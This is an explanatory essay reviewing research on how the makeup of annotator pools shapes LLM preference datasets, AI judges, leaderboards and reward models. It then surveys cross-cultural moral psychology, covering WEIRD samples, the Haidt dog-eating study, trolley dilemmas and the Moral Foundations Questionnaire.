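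These percentages are less precise than they look. The real gaps between the six models were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. Jha gives the closest pair a 38% chance of swapping, so the chance of at least one swap among the six can't be lower than that. Applying the same method to the real gaps gives about 60%. Jha also got 28% by resampling the items, and treats the match as a reason to trust the estimates for larger rankings, but the match looks like a coincidence. The underlying argument is still sound, because adding models to the same range makes the gaps smaller and swaps more likely. But a swap may not matter much if the two models were practically tied.

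Public rankings can be very close. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) looked for the most influential votes on Chatbot Arena, a voting site, and found that removing two of 57,477 put a different model first. On MT-Bench, it took 92 of 3,355. These are worst cases, since anyone is unlikely to lose exactly those votes by accident. The two leading Arena models were also both versions of GPT-4. But when the leaders are this close, a modest change in who votes could easily decide which one comes first.

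A much larger ranking did change with the makeup of the pool. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom compare 28 models in conversations on topics of their choice. All three work for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in showing that the choice of participants matters. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. For example, Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those 55 and over. In the United Kingdom, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

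Some of this movement is noise, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. But noise should affect the results for ethnicity and politics at least as much, since those attributes divide people into more groups, so the larger effect of age is probably real. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro still had a 95.6% probability of being the best model for the two populations as a whole.

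### Which humans does an AI judge agree with?

A stable ranking offers little assurance for uses of preference data that depend on individual labels, such as training a reward model or checking an AI judge. Developers often check a judge by measuring how often it agrees with people.

Jha had three open-weight models each judge 2,500 MultiPref comparisons. All three agreed more often with the crowdworkers' majority than with the experts', by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. The first model matched the crowdworkers on 53.8% of items and the experts on 46.9%, so its developer could report a better score by testing it against the cheaper annotators.

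This tendency is small and fairly uncertain. The figures cover only items where the judge gave the same verdict after the two responses were swapped. In Jha's main analysis, which was planned in advance and covered all items, the gaps were 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and for two of the judges the margin of error around the gap reached zero. Swapping the responses reversed the judges' verdicts on 24–45% of items, a much bigger problem than the choice of pool.

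On the machine-written summaries that Narayanan reanalyzed, the AI judge instead agreed more with the experts than with the crowdworkers. Agreement with the experts generally rose with the size of the judge, but agreement with the crowdworkers hardly changed. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) also finds that two newer judges agree more with experts than with crowdworkers on coherence, consistency and relevance, though not on fluency.

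There is no good evidence that AI judges generally favor crowdworkers' choices. Which annotator pool they match depends on the task, and nobody has yet explained why. The match matters for alignment data because a judge that resembles one pool will tend to repeat that pool's choices across the items it labels.

### What PRISM's participants preferred

Annotators differ by country and demographic group as well as by expertise. Kirk and colleagues built PRISM to study these differences on topics where they expected people to disagree. They recruited all 1,500 participants, who were born in 75 countries, through Prolific. For the United Kingdom and the United States, they used samples of at least 300 people matched to simplified census data on age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere, they ran 33 separate country studies, with quotas that gave each world region a similar number of participants.

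The full dataset therefore combines two nearly representative national samples with a roughly balanced sample of the rest of the world. It doesn't represent the world's population. All the participants spoke English, and they were still disproportionately White, Western and educated. Even the two national samples differed somewhat from recent census figures.

Each participant was asked to hold six conversations with AI models: two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models responded to the opening prompt, and the participant rated each response on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The final dataset has 8,011 conversations.

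The ranking of the 21 models varied considerably by region. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. These shifts are among the largest, and the regional groups are small. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 people from the same full pool, the scores of the top ten models still varied a good deal from sample to sample.

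Participants also chose their own prompts, and model rankings depended on the subject. Zephyr, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations but not in unrestricted ones, and Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. If people in one region ask more about subjects that a model handles badly, the model will rank lower there even if everyone judges its answers the same way. Kirk and colleagues reduced this problem by using equal numbers of each conversation type, but people still discussed different things within each type.

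Because only one person rated the responses in each conversation, the effect of who was rating can't be fully separated from the effect of the topic they chose. The best available substitute is to compare clusters of nearly identical prompts from different people. In one cluster, seven religious and seven nonreligious participants had asked whether God exists. Ratings still differed between people within these clusters, which suggests that topic choice doesn't explain all the differences. But the participants did not all rate the same responses, so this is weaker evidence than having them judge a shared set.

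### Who gets to choose the model?

Kirk and colleagues also used PRISM to test how the choice of annotators affects everyone else. They drew a small group at random, picked the model that this group rated highest on average, and imagined giving it to the whole population. They measured the population's welfare by its average rating of the chosen model and by how often people rated that model's response highest among those they saw. They repeated this many times with groups of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people from the representative samples, and with groups of 100 men, 100 White people or 100 people aged 45 and over.

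Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that served the population less well. Groups of US men also tended to pick worse models, both for the US population and for people who were not men, than representative groups of the same size. More surprisingly, groups of 100 White Americans picked slightly better models for the population as a whole than representative groups of 100 did, but left non-White people worse off. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would conclude that the all-White groups were better.

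In the US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice among the responses shown. That is well above the 25% expected from random choice among four responses, but participants still preferred another model most of the time. If they had compared all 21 models at once, the share choosing the most popular model could only have been lower.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that we should not expect a single model to satisfy a whole population. That seems right, but the 45% does not measure how much people's values differ. The same person could prefer one model's recipes and another's answer about abortion, and any model can give an unusually good or bad response. The experiment was also a choice among finished models, most of whose differences had nothing to do with PRISM's participants, so it does not show whether those participants' feedback would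 produce different models.

### Training on one group's feedback

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses to prompts about gender. Participants used five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. Each person rated five of 1,761 responses, so each response received about three ratings.

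Some groups were consistently stricter than others. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% higher on emotional awareness than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher than White participants did. (These percentages come from a regression that works with odds, so they probably don't mean that the average scores differed by that much.)

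The researchers then trained seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal amounts of feedback from each group. Models trained on liberals' feedback scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'. Those trained on White participants' feedback scored about 5 points higher than those trained on Black participants'. Training on women's feedback produced responses about 3.5 points less toxic than training on men's.

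In each case, the model trained on the stricter group's feedback scored better. This may be because strict annotators mark more responses as bad, which gives the model more examples of what to avoid. But the scores came from GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time. Black participants might well have preferred the model trained on Black participants' feedback, but finding out would require asking them.

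All seven models also learned from the same ratings, so their agreement shows that the result is not peculiar to one model, but not that another sample of conservatives or women would produce it. And because each person rated only five responses, the groups' training data covered partly different items. Training models on two random halves of the same group's feedback would show how much models differ even when the group stays the same. Without that comparison, an effect of 3 to 5 points is promising but preliminary evidence that a group's values carry over into a model.

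How the researchers combined the ratings affected toxicity more than whether men or women supplied them. Compared with an untrained model, training on every individual rating lowered toxicity by 0.242, while training on majority votes lowered it by 0.158. That difference of 0.084 is more than twice the 0.035 difference between men's and women's feedback. Training only on responses that everyone had rated identically lowered toxicity by 0.039.

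Part of this is due to the amount of data, since annotators gave differing ratings to about 85% of the responses and requiring complete agreement discarded them all. But averaging the ratings left one label per response, as majority voting did, and still lowered toxicity by 0.229. Averaging may have worked better because it preserves some information about how far people disagreed. A developer can therefore recruit a varied pool and lose much of the benefit when combining their ratings.

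### What do Reddit users, arena voters and paid annotators reward?

Most developers combine existing datasets from very different annotator pools rather than collecting data from separate demographic groups. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared the preferences recorded in seven such datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers.

The method converts each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one response's list from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder breaks this difference into a few recurring features, and a language model describes each one in words, such as "uses emojis" or "refuses the request". A regression then estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, after accounting for length. The table gives some of the results.

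| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 points |
| PRISM | Won't give a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| PRISM | Gives a definitive opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 points |
| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
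| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 points |

Several preferences conflict across datasets. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped on LMArena, but PRISM's participants disliked it more than any other feature in the comparison. A reward model trained on a mix of these datasets gets contradictory training signals, and it may learn the preferences in the larger dataset simply because that dataset has more examples.

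Some of these differences may come from the conditions the pools worked under rather than from the people in them. Anthropic's annotators were doing paid work on a chatbot that was meant to be helpful and harmless. Someone who visits a voting site and asks for sexual or violent content presumably wants it and will vote against a refusal. The candidate responses also matter. PRISM and Community Alignment gave participants the same instruction to discuss their values, but produced different kinds of preferences because the researchers generated the responses differently. So the study shows that the datasets conflict, but not how much of the conflict would remain if Reddit users and paid annotators judged the same items.

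Movva and colleagues also show how strongly a reward model depends on such labels. They took LMArena comparisons in which one response refused a harmful request and the other complied, and reversed the voters' choices in up to 1,000 of them. Before the change, the reward model chose the safe answer in 8.9% of a benchmark's safety questions, below the 25% expected from guessing. Afterwards it chose the safe answer in 46.2%, and it did no worse on other tasks. Reversing votes in the same way also changed LMArena's ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points.

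This is the clearest evidence here that changing labels changes a model's behavior, because the prompts and responses stayed the same. However, the researchers changed the labels by overruling the voters on a question where they thought the voters were wrong, not by bringing in new annotators. A pool that disapproved of harmful answers might have had a similar effect, but only if its members disagreed with the original voters as consistently as the researchers did.

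### Whose opinions do reward models reflect?

Another approach is to measure which people a finished reward model agrees with. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, compared nine reward models with the ratings in PRISM. For each pair of responses, they checked whether the model scored the participant's preferred one higher. They then calculated the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement.

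Depending on the reward model, the gap was 8–16 percentage points for religion, 3–8 for location, 4–8 for ethnicity and 1–6 for gender. Li and colleagues suggest these differences may reflect where annotators live, since data labeling is concentrated in certain countries, while men and women may be more evenly represented. They had no information about the annotators behind the nine models, so this is a guess. The size of the gaps is also hard to interpret. The gap between the highest and lowest groups tends to grow with the number of groups, and small religious groups can have unusually high or low agreement by chance. PRISM's participants also rated answers to their own prompts, so a reward model may agree less with one group because that group asked harder questions.

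Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, avoided the last problem by using US opinion surveys in which every group answered the same questions. Seven open reward models scored each possible answer, and Elle converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Some models matched the public much better than others, but the ranking of groups from best to worst matched was broadly similar across models (the average rank correlation was 0.67). People with low incomes, people with less education and Southerners ranked near the top. Hindus, Buddhists, atheists and people who were very liberal or very conservative ranked near the bottom.

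We would not expect this if reward models simply copied the young graduates who were common in several early annotator pools. The method may partly explain it. If a reward model gives similar scores to all the answers, its percentages will be fairly even, and it will look most like groups whose opinions are evenly divided. Groups with strong shared views will look badly represented whatever those views are, which would explain why both political extremes rank low. Elle's models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking may not hold for current ones. Telling a reward model to answer as a member of a group did not reliably bring it closer to that group's opinions.

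Even a real match between a reward model and a group wouldn't show that members of the group had labeled the model's data. A reward model starts out as a language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports that it keeps some of the values it had before it was trained on any preference comparisons. The researchers had reward models score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma tended to favor words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and independence, such as "freedom".

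To rule out differences in the annotators, Christian and colleagues trained Gemma and Llama reward models on identical preference data. The gap between them narrowed early in training but never closed with 77,000 comparisons. It took roughly 100,000 or more to bring the two close together, and models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after that many. The gap was measured on one-word answers, which are far from normal conversation, so it may matter less in practice. Still, two developers could hire the same annotators, ask them the same questions and end up with reward models that favor different values. To isolate the effect of the annotators, researchers would have to keep the starting model, prompts and responses the same, change only who judges them, and then ask people from each group what they think of the resulting models.

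## What did moral psychology learn from its own narrow samples?

Psychologists drew conclusions about people in general from small, selected groups, often American university students, long before AI developers began collecting preference comparisons. Researchers have since repeated some well-known studies of moral judgment in other countries and social classes, so we can see which findings changed with the sample.

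Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The weirdest people in the world?*, called psychology's usual participants WEIRD, meaning that they come from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. The paper's main sampling figures come from Jeffrey Arnett's 2008 analysis of top journals in six branches of psychology from 2003 to 2007. Of the people studied, 68% were from the United States and 96% were from Western industrialized countries, which had 12% of the world's population. Someone in those countries was therefore about 176 times as likely to be studied as someone elsewhere. In the leading journal of social psychology, 67% of the American samples consisted entirely of psychology students.

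Henrich and colleagues' second claim was that WEIRD people are often outliers. They reviewed comparisons between societies on subjects from visual illusions to fairness and moral reasoning, and found that Western participants, and Americans in particular, were often near one end of the range. Neuroanthropology's *We agree it's WEIRD, but is it WEIRD enough?* (2010) calls this the more controversial claim, and Henrich and colleagues acknowledge that it rests on a fairly small set of comparisons. But a pool can misrepresent a population's consensus without being extreme, if it differs from the population on the items in question.

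Henrich and colleagues suggest that it is reasonable to generalize from a narrow sample if there is good evidence that people vary little on the matter, or if the sample is near the middle of the human range. They left personal values out of their review because researchers already expected those to vary, and looked only at traits that many psychologists had assumed to be universal. A developer who treats one pool's value judgments as everyone's is therefore making a bolder assumption than the psychologists Henrich and colleagues criticized.

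### Harmless offenses in Brazil and the United States

In the 1980s, psychologists disagreed about whether morality everywhere concerns harm, rights and justice. The anthropologist Richard Shweder and colleagues had found that people in the Indian town of Bhubaneswar treated many rules about food and clothing, such as the rule that widows should not eat fish, as universal moral obligations, while Americans saw some of them as mere customs. Critics replied that people in Bhubaneswar believed fish would increase a widow's sexual appetite and lead her to offend her dead husband's spirit. Because they thought eating fish would harm someone and Americans did not, the two groups might have shared the same moral principle but held different beliefs about the facts.

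Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, tried to separate these explanations. They wrote stories about acts that were offensive but harmed nobody, such as a woman cutting up her country's flag to clean her bathroom, or a family eating their dog after a car killed it. They asked 180 adults and 180 children whether anyone was hurt, whether the act would bother them, and whether somebody should stop or punish the person. Participants came from Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, the wealthier Porto Alegre and the poorer Recife. In each city, half were of high social class and half of low.

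The table gives the share of adults who wanted the person in the story stopped or punished. Each row represents 30 people. In the first story, a girl pushes a boy off a swing and hurts him.

| Group | Pushing a boy off a swing | Eating the dead dog | Average of five harmless offenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia, students | 100% | 10% | 19% |
| Philadelphia, lower class | 100% | 80% | 63% |
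| Porto Alegre, students | 93% | 33% | 34% |
| Porto Alegre, lower class | 87% | 50% | 57% |
| Recife, students | 80% | 40% | 35% |
| Recife, lower class | 77% | 57% | 63% |

A study of students alone would have found Americans about 15 points more permissive than Brazilians on the harmless offenses, while a study of the lower-class groups alone would have found almost no difference between the countries. The gap between classes was at least 23 points in every city, and 44 points in Philadelphia. The Philadelphia students, the easiest group for an American psychologist to recruit, were also the most unusual group in the study.

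The groups did not differ significantly in how often they thought someone had been harmed. When Haidt and colleagues counted only answers from people who had called an act both harmless and offensive, the gap in Philadelphia grew to 78% versus 16%. This is good evidence that different beliefs about victims don't explain the result, although some participants may have sensed a harm they couldn't put into words. The cause of the gap is less clear, because the Philadelphia students were all White and were recruited on a university walkway, while the lower-class participants there were all Black and were recruited outside a McDonald's.

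On the dog story, the two Philadelphia groups happen to split exactly as groups A and B did in the earlier invented example. Two students would therefore agree about 82% of the time, but two people from an even mix of both groups would agree only 50.5% of the time, so a pool of only students would have greatly overstated consensus across the two groups.

### How much do intentions matter?

Western law and everyday morality usually treat an accident as less serious than the same act done on purpose, and many psychologists assumed that people everywhere do the same. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) tested that assumption with 322 people in ten societies: eight small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or small farmers, plus Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine.

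Participants heard stories in which someone hit another person, poisoned a village well, took someone's bag or broke a food taboo. In some versions the person acted deliberately or had a motive, and in others the act was accidental or the person had a reason not to do it. Participants used five-point scales to rate how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect the person's reputation.

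Overall, the odds of a judgment one point harsher were about five times as high when the act was intentional. They were 20 times as high for theft and 7 times as high for poisoning, but only 1.5 times as high for breaking a food taboo. Intentions mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. They had no significant overall effect among the Himba of Namibia or on the Fijian island of Yasawa, where custom in some situations discourages speculating about others' reasons. In several societies, people judged accidentally poisoning a well almost as harshly as doing it on purpose.

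People in virtually all the societies, including Yasawa, were much more lenient towards someone who struck an attacker in self-defense, or who hit a person to reach a bucket and put out a fire. Insanity and honest mistakes excused a blow in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa but not on Yasawa. A sincere belief that hitting weak people was good for them did not make people more lenient in any of the societies.

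Barrett and colleagues conclude that people in every society take reasons for action into account in some way, but that societies differ in when those reasons matter and how much. The first half is firmer than the details about any one society. With about 32 people per society, only around 16 would have judged the intentional or motivated version of a given story, so a real effect could easily fail to reach significance. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* adds that people everywhere judge some acts only by what happened. Barrett and colleagues give speeding in Los Angeles as an example. Societies may therefore differ mainly in how many situations they judge this way.

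### When equal scores do not mean equal values

Stories like these are slow to administer, so many researchers use questionnaires. One of the most popular, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, is based on the theory that people everywhere build their moralities on a few basic concerns, which the original version listed as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Much of the data used to validate the questionnaire came from visitors to YourMorals.org.

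Atari, Haidt and colleagues, in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), revised the questionnaire using data from 25 populations, who answered in their local languages. The most important change split fairness into equality, the view that people should receive the same, and proportionality, the view that they should receive what their effort or contribution deserves. Scores on the two were only weakly related, which suggests that they are not aspects of a single value. The average correlation across 19 countries was 0.21. It was highest in the United Arab Emirates, at 0.47, and close to zero in Belgium, where wanting equal incomes hardly predicted whether someone also wanted hard work to be rewarded.

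Conservatives tended to score higher on proportionality and liberals on equality, which matters for any dataset that asks annotators which response is fairer. A pool with few conservatives could agree about which of two answers on wages is fairer, while a more mixed pool that cares just as much about fairness would split. Researchers using the original questionnaire would not have predicted this, because its single fairness score didn't distinguish proportionality from equality.

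Comparing scores between countries raises a further problem. Write v for how strongly a person holds a value. Their answer to a questionnaire item is then roughly

answer = τ + λv + noise,

where τ, the intercept, is the answer we would expect from someone with v = 0, and λ, the loading, is how much the answer rises as v increases. Measurement invariance means that the items work the same way in every group. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* distinguishes three levels. Configural invariance requires only that the same items measure the same value in each group. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, so that a one-unit increase in the value has the same meaning everywhere. Scalar invariance requires equal intercepts as well, and researchers normally need it to compare average scores.

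Suppose an item asks whether the body is a temple. People in one country read this as a religious claim, and the intercept is 2. People in another read it as advice about healthy living that almost anyone would accept, and the intercept is 3. If the loading is 1 in both countries, a person who answers 4 has an underlying value of 2 in the first country but only 1 in the second. The same difference in intercepts could also make two countries with identical values look different.

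Atari and colleagues included such an item, and it was the least comparable of their purity items. Their method tolerates some differences between countries, with the usual limit that no more than 25% of an item set's parameters may vary. Care passed easily, with about 5% of its intercepts varying. Loyalty only just passed, at 24.6%, and purity failed, at 39.5%. Purity was also the most strongly related to cultural distance from the United States. Its average score ranged from 2.51 in Ireland to 4.19 in Egypt, on a five-point scale. A gap that large probably reflects some real difference in values, but we can't say how much.

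Even when a questionnaire passes the test, a country whose people give lower answers to every item about a value will usually appear less committed to that value. Japan had the lowest average on five of the six foundations, including care. The Japanese participants may care less about suffering than people in the other 18 countries, or they may be less inclined to tick "strongly agree", and the test can't distinguish these explanations.

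Researchers also disagree about whether the original five foundations hold up across cultures. Atari and colleagues cite a test in 27 countries that found the short version of the questionnaire unsuitable for comparing them. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory* used data from 30 societies and concluded that the five-part structure is stable in both WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a shared structure is only the first of the three levels. It would mean that purity is a recognizable concern in each society, but a score of 4 could still mean different things in different societies.

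Numerical ratings from annotators have the same weakness. For instance, a lower average offensiveness rating in one of D3's regions could reflect greater tolerance or a different use of the scale. Few alignment datasets report a test of invariance.

### Large samples that selected themselves

One response to narrow samples is to collect much larger ones online. The best-known attempt is the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. MIT News reports that the site gathered nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, with at least 100 responses from each of 130 countries. The researchers found three broad clusters of countries, which they called western, eastern and southern. People in the southern cluster, which includes much of Latin America, were more inclined to spare the young over the old.

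The Moral Machine experiment relied on people who heard about its website, had internet access and found the puzzles interesting, rather than on samples drawn from each country. Its 40 million decisions make random error tiny, but they don't correct for the absence of people who never visited. Age, education, gender, income, politics and religion made no marked difference to moral preferences among the 491,921 visitors who gave their demographic details. This is only partly reassuring, because every group compared was made up of people who had chosen to play.

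A second mode of the website offered three versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. In Switch, a man can divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one worker. In Loop, the side track rejoins the main one, and the trolley stops only because it hits the worker. In Footbridge, the man must push someone onto the track to stop the trolley. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analyzed answers from 70,000 people.

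In all 42 countries, participants were most willing to sacrifice one person in Switch (81% on average across countries), less willing in Loop (72%) and least willing in Footbridge (51%). But overall willingness varied a great deal between countries, and was much higher in the United States than in China or Japan. Awad and colleagues warn against treating this as a simple East-West difference, because the United States was near the top of the Western countries, China and Japan were near the bottom of the Eastern ones, and Asian countries varied widely among themselves.

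The researchers estimate that a third of the participants were young, college-educated men, and suggest that this may help explain why so many people were willing to push someone off the footbridge. If 65% of such men and 45% of everyone else would push, a sample in which these men make up a third would show about 52% in favor. If they were only 5% of the population, the true figure would be 46%. A skew of this size can reverse the majority on Footbridge, but it is very unlikely to reverse the order of Switch and Footbridge, which were 30 points apart. It could more easily reverse the order of Switch and Loop, which were 9 points apart.

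*Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022), by Bago and colleagues, tested similar questions in 45 countries. In the Western, Eastern and Southern clusters, people were less willing to sacrifice someone when doing so required personal force, such as a push. In Western countries, force mattered more when the death was the means of saving the others rather than a side effect. The evidence for this pattern was inconclusive in the Eastern and Southern clusters, and depended on which participants the researchers excluded.

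It is still unclear why willingness to sacrifice differs between countries. Awad and colleagues found that people were more willing in countries where it is easy to form new relationships, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.67 across 23 countries. Earlier research had found that people distrust those who endorse sacrifice, so endorsing it may be riskier where friends are hard to replace. If so, some of the difference could be in what people are willing to say. Bago and colleagues found no strong link between willingness to sacrifice and how individualist or collectivist a country was.

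*Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* also questions what the shared order of the dilemmas means.

Awad and colleagues attribute it to basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms, but that paper objects that they give no evidence for this. Nearly every country could also have norms against pushing people to their deaths.

### What people seem to share

The strongest evidence that societies share moral values comes from ethnographic records. In a 2019 study, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse searched anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies for moral judgments of seven cooperative behaviors: helping family, helping one's group, returning favors, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting others' property. They found the behavior judged good in 961 of 962 cases. The exception was in Chuuk, Micronesia, where people could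 admire open theft as a display of dominance.

This is impressive, particularly because many of these societies had little contact with one another. But it concerns whether people approve of a behavior, not what they do when two approved behaviors conflict. Someone who approves of both helping family and dividing resources fairly still has to decide whether to give a job to a cousin. An anthropologist's description of a society's values also gives little information about how many of its members share them.

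People in different societies also seem to share some habits of judgment. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* covered five small-scale societies and two large ones. People generally condemned an act less if it happened long ago or far away, or if a local authority approved of it. If this also applies to annotation, annotators may be more lenient about content that affects people in a distant country than those people would be. The study didn't test this.

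Many Labs 2, a 2018 project led by Richard Klein, is often cited against the WEIRD critique. It repeated 28 psychology experiments with about 15,000 people in 36 countries and found that most results varied little between samples. When an effect failed to appear, it usually failed everywhere. Few effects differed between WEIRD and less WEIRD samples.

The project's trolley results show how much sample size matters. Awad and colleagues report that participants significantly preferred sacrifice in Switch to sacrifice in Loop in 11 of 19 countries. In six others the difference was in the same direction but not significant, and in two it was reversed. The reversals may reflect small samples rather than cultural variation, since those two countries typically had only about 39 people per dilemma. When Awad and colleagues had at least 200 people in every country, they found the same order everywhere.

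Many Labs 2 is good evidence that the country of a sample often matters less than psychologists had feared. It is weaker evidence about consensus on values, for two reasons. Many of its participants were students, and the results from Philadelphia, Porto Alegre and Recife show that students in different countries can resemble each other more than they resemble their poorer neighbors. Most of the experiments also measured the difference between two conditions rather than the level of approval. Suppose 80% of people in one country accept the sacrifice in Switch and 60% accept it in Footbridge, while the figures in another country are 60% and 40%. The difference is 20 points in both countries, but only in the first does a majority accept the sacrifice in Footbridge.

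### Is WEIRD a useful label?

The WEIRD label has helped researchers notice who is missing from their samples, but it is a crude guide to whom they should recruit because it groups together everyone who isn't WEIRD, which is most of humanity. Awad and colleagues found large differences within Asia, and Barrett and colleagues found that small-scale societies differed from one another. A sample from one non-Western country would therefore not represent the rest.

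The label also makes Western countries look more uniform than they are. Both groups in Philadelphia lived in a Western, industrialized, rich and democratic country, but the lower-class participants, who averaged 11.5 years of schooling, wanted to stop or punish harmless offenses about as often as lower-class people in Recife did. The acronym includes education and wealth, but researchers usually apply it to whole countries, and it leaves out race, religion and politics.

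Henrich and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They compared industrialized societies with small-scale ones, then Western societies with others, then Americans with other Westerners, and then educated Americans with less educated ones. They cautioned that these contrasts don't form a single scale and may have different explanations. Later work often uses a single scale. Atari and colleagues, for instance, measured each country's cultural distance from the United States. This distance is more informative than two categories, but two countries can be equally far from the United States in opposite directions.

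Psychology's samples have broadened only slowly. *The neglected 95% revisited*, a 2021 follow-up to Arnett's analysis, found that the American share of samples in the same journals had fallen to a little over 60%. Most of the change came from other English-speaking countries and Western Europe, so the great majority of the world's population was still missing. Even studies that add many countries can reach a similar kind of person in each. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) quotes Atari and colleagues' caution that their participants were "educated enough to complete the surveys online".

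### Shared principles, different verdicts

Across these studies, people agreed more about general principles than about how to apply them or which should come first. Most people in all six of Haidt and colleagues' adult groups wanted to stop or punish a girl who hurt another child, but they disagreed about whether an act that hurt nobody was anyone else's business. People nearly everywhere accepted self-defense as an excuse, but people in fewer places accepted an honest mistake as one.

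Measured consensus therefore depends on how general the items are. Suppose a population has two equal groups, and in each group 95% think a chatbot should be helpful and 95% think it should be cautious. Two randomly chosen people will agree about 90% of the time on either principle. Then suppose a user asks about a risky but legal diet, and the chatbot can't be both fully helpful and fully cautious. If 80% of one group and 20% of the other put helpfulness first, agreement falls to 50%. A developer who asks the public to vote on broad principles may find a consensus that disappears when annotators judge actual responses.

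The trolley results suggest that comparisons could sometimes carry over between populations better than yes-or-no labels. People in 42 countries ranked the three dilemmas in the same order, but countries differed on whether pushing the man was acceptable. Similarly, two pools might agree that one joke is more offensive than another but disagree about whether either is offensive. This advantage probably applies only when the two options differ in how far they violate the same principle. If one response is kinder and the other more honest, annotators have to rank two principles, and people from different backgrounds may well disagree about that ranking.

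Researchers have used national surveys to study whose values language models express. *Which Humans?* (2023), an early example by Atari, Xue and colleagues, compared a GPT model's answers to the World Values Survey with those of people in 65 countries. The model's answers were less similar to those from countries culturally more distant from the United States, with a correlation of about −0.7. In 2024, Tao and colleagues tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and found that their answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Asking the newer models to answer as someone from a particular country brought their answers closer to that country's in most cases.

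These models are several generations old, so the size of the tilt may have changed. We also can't tell from these results how much of it came from annotators, since models can keep values from their earlier training on text, as Christian and colleagues found for reward models. Survey answers are also fairly general, so a model could match a country's average answer on the importance of obedience and still give users there advice about their parents that most of them would reject.

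## How much of the measured agreement comes from the questions and options rather than the people?

Even a pool that matches the target population perfectly can show too much or too little agreement because of the questions, answer options and instructions, which survey researchers call the instrument. In most preference comparisons, for example, language models wrote the responses, so annotators can disagree only about differences that the models happened to produce.

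Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Half the population would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and half a secular one. If both responses are secular and one is better written, 85% of each group might choose the better one, and two randomly chosen people would agree 74.5% of the time. If the people and the prompt stay the same but one response is religious and the other secular, and 85% of each group choose the one that suits them, the votes split evenly and agreement falls to 50%.

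When two responses are nearly identical, annotators choose more or less at random, so measured agreement falls towards 50% even though nobody disagrees. False consensus is more likely when the responses differ in quality but express the same values.

### Do models offer people a real choice?

Before building Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues compared what people want from chatbots with what models produce. YouGov surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing. Each prompt came with three responses chosen to differ in values (one at each extreme and one balanced) and the default response from Meta's Llama 3.3 model. Each participant chose a favorite response to each of 20 prompts.

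The main analysis uses two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasize individual autonomy. Participants scored 1 for choosing a secular or self-expression response, 0.5 for a balanced one and 0 for a traditional or survival one, and the researchers averaged each person's scores.

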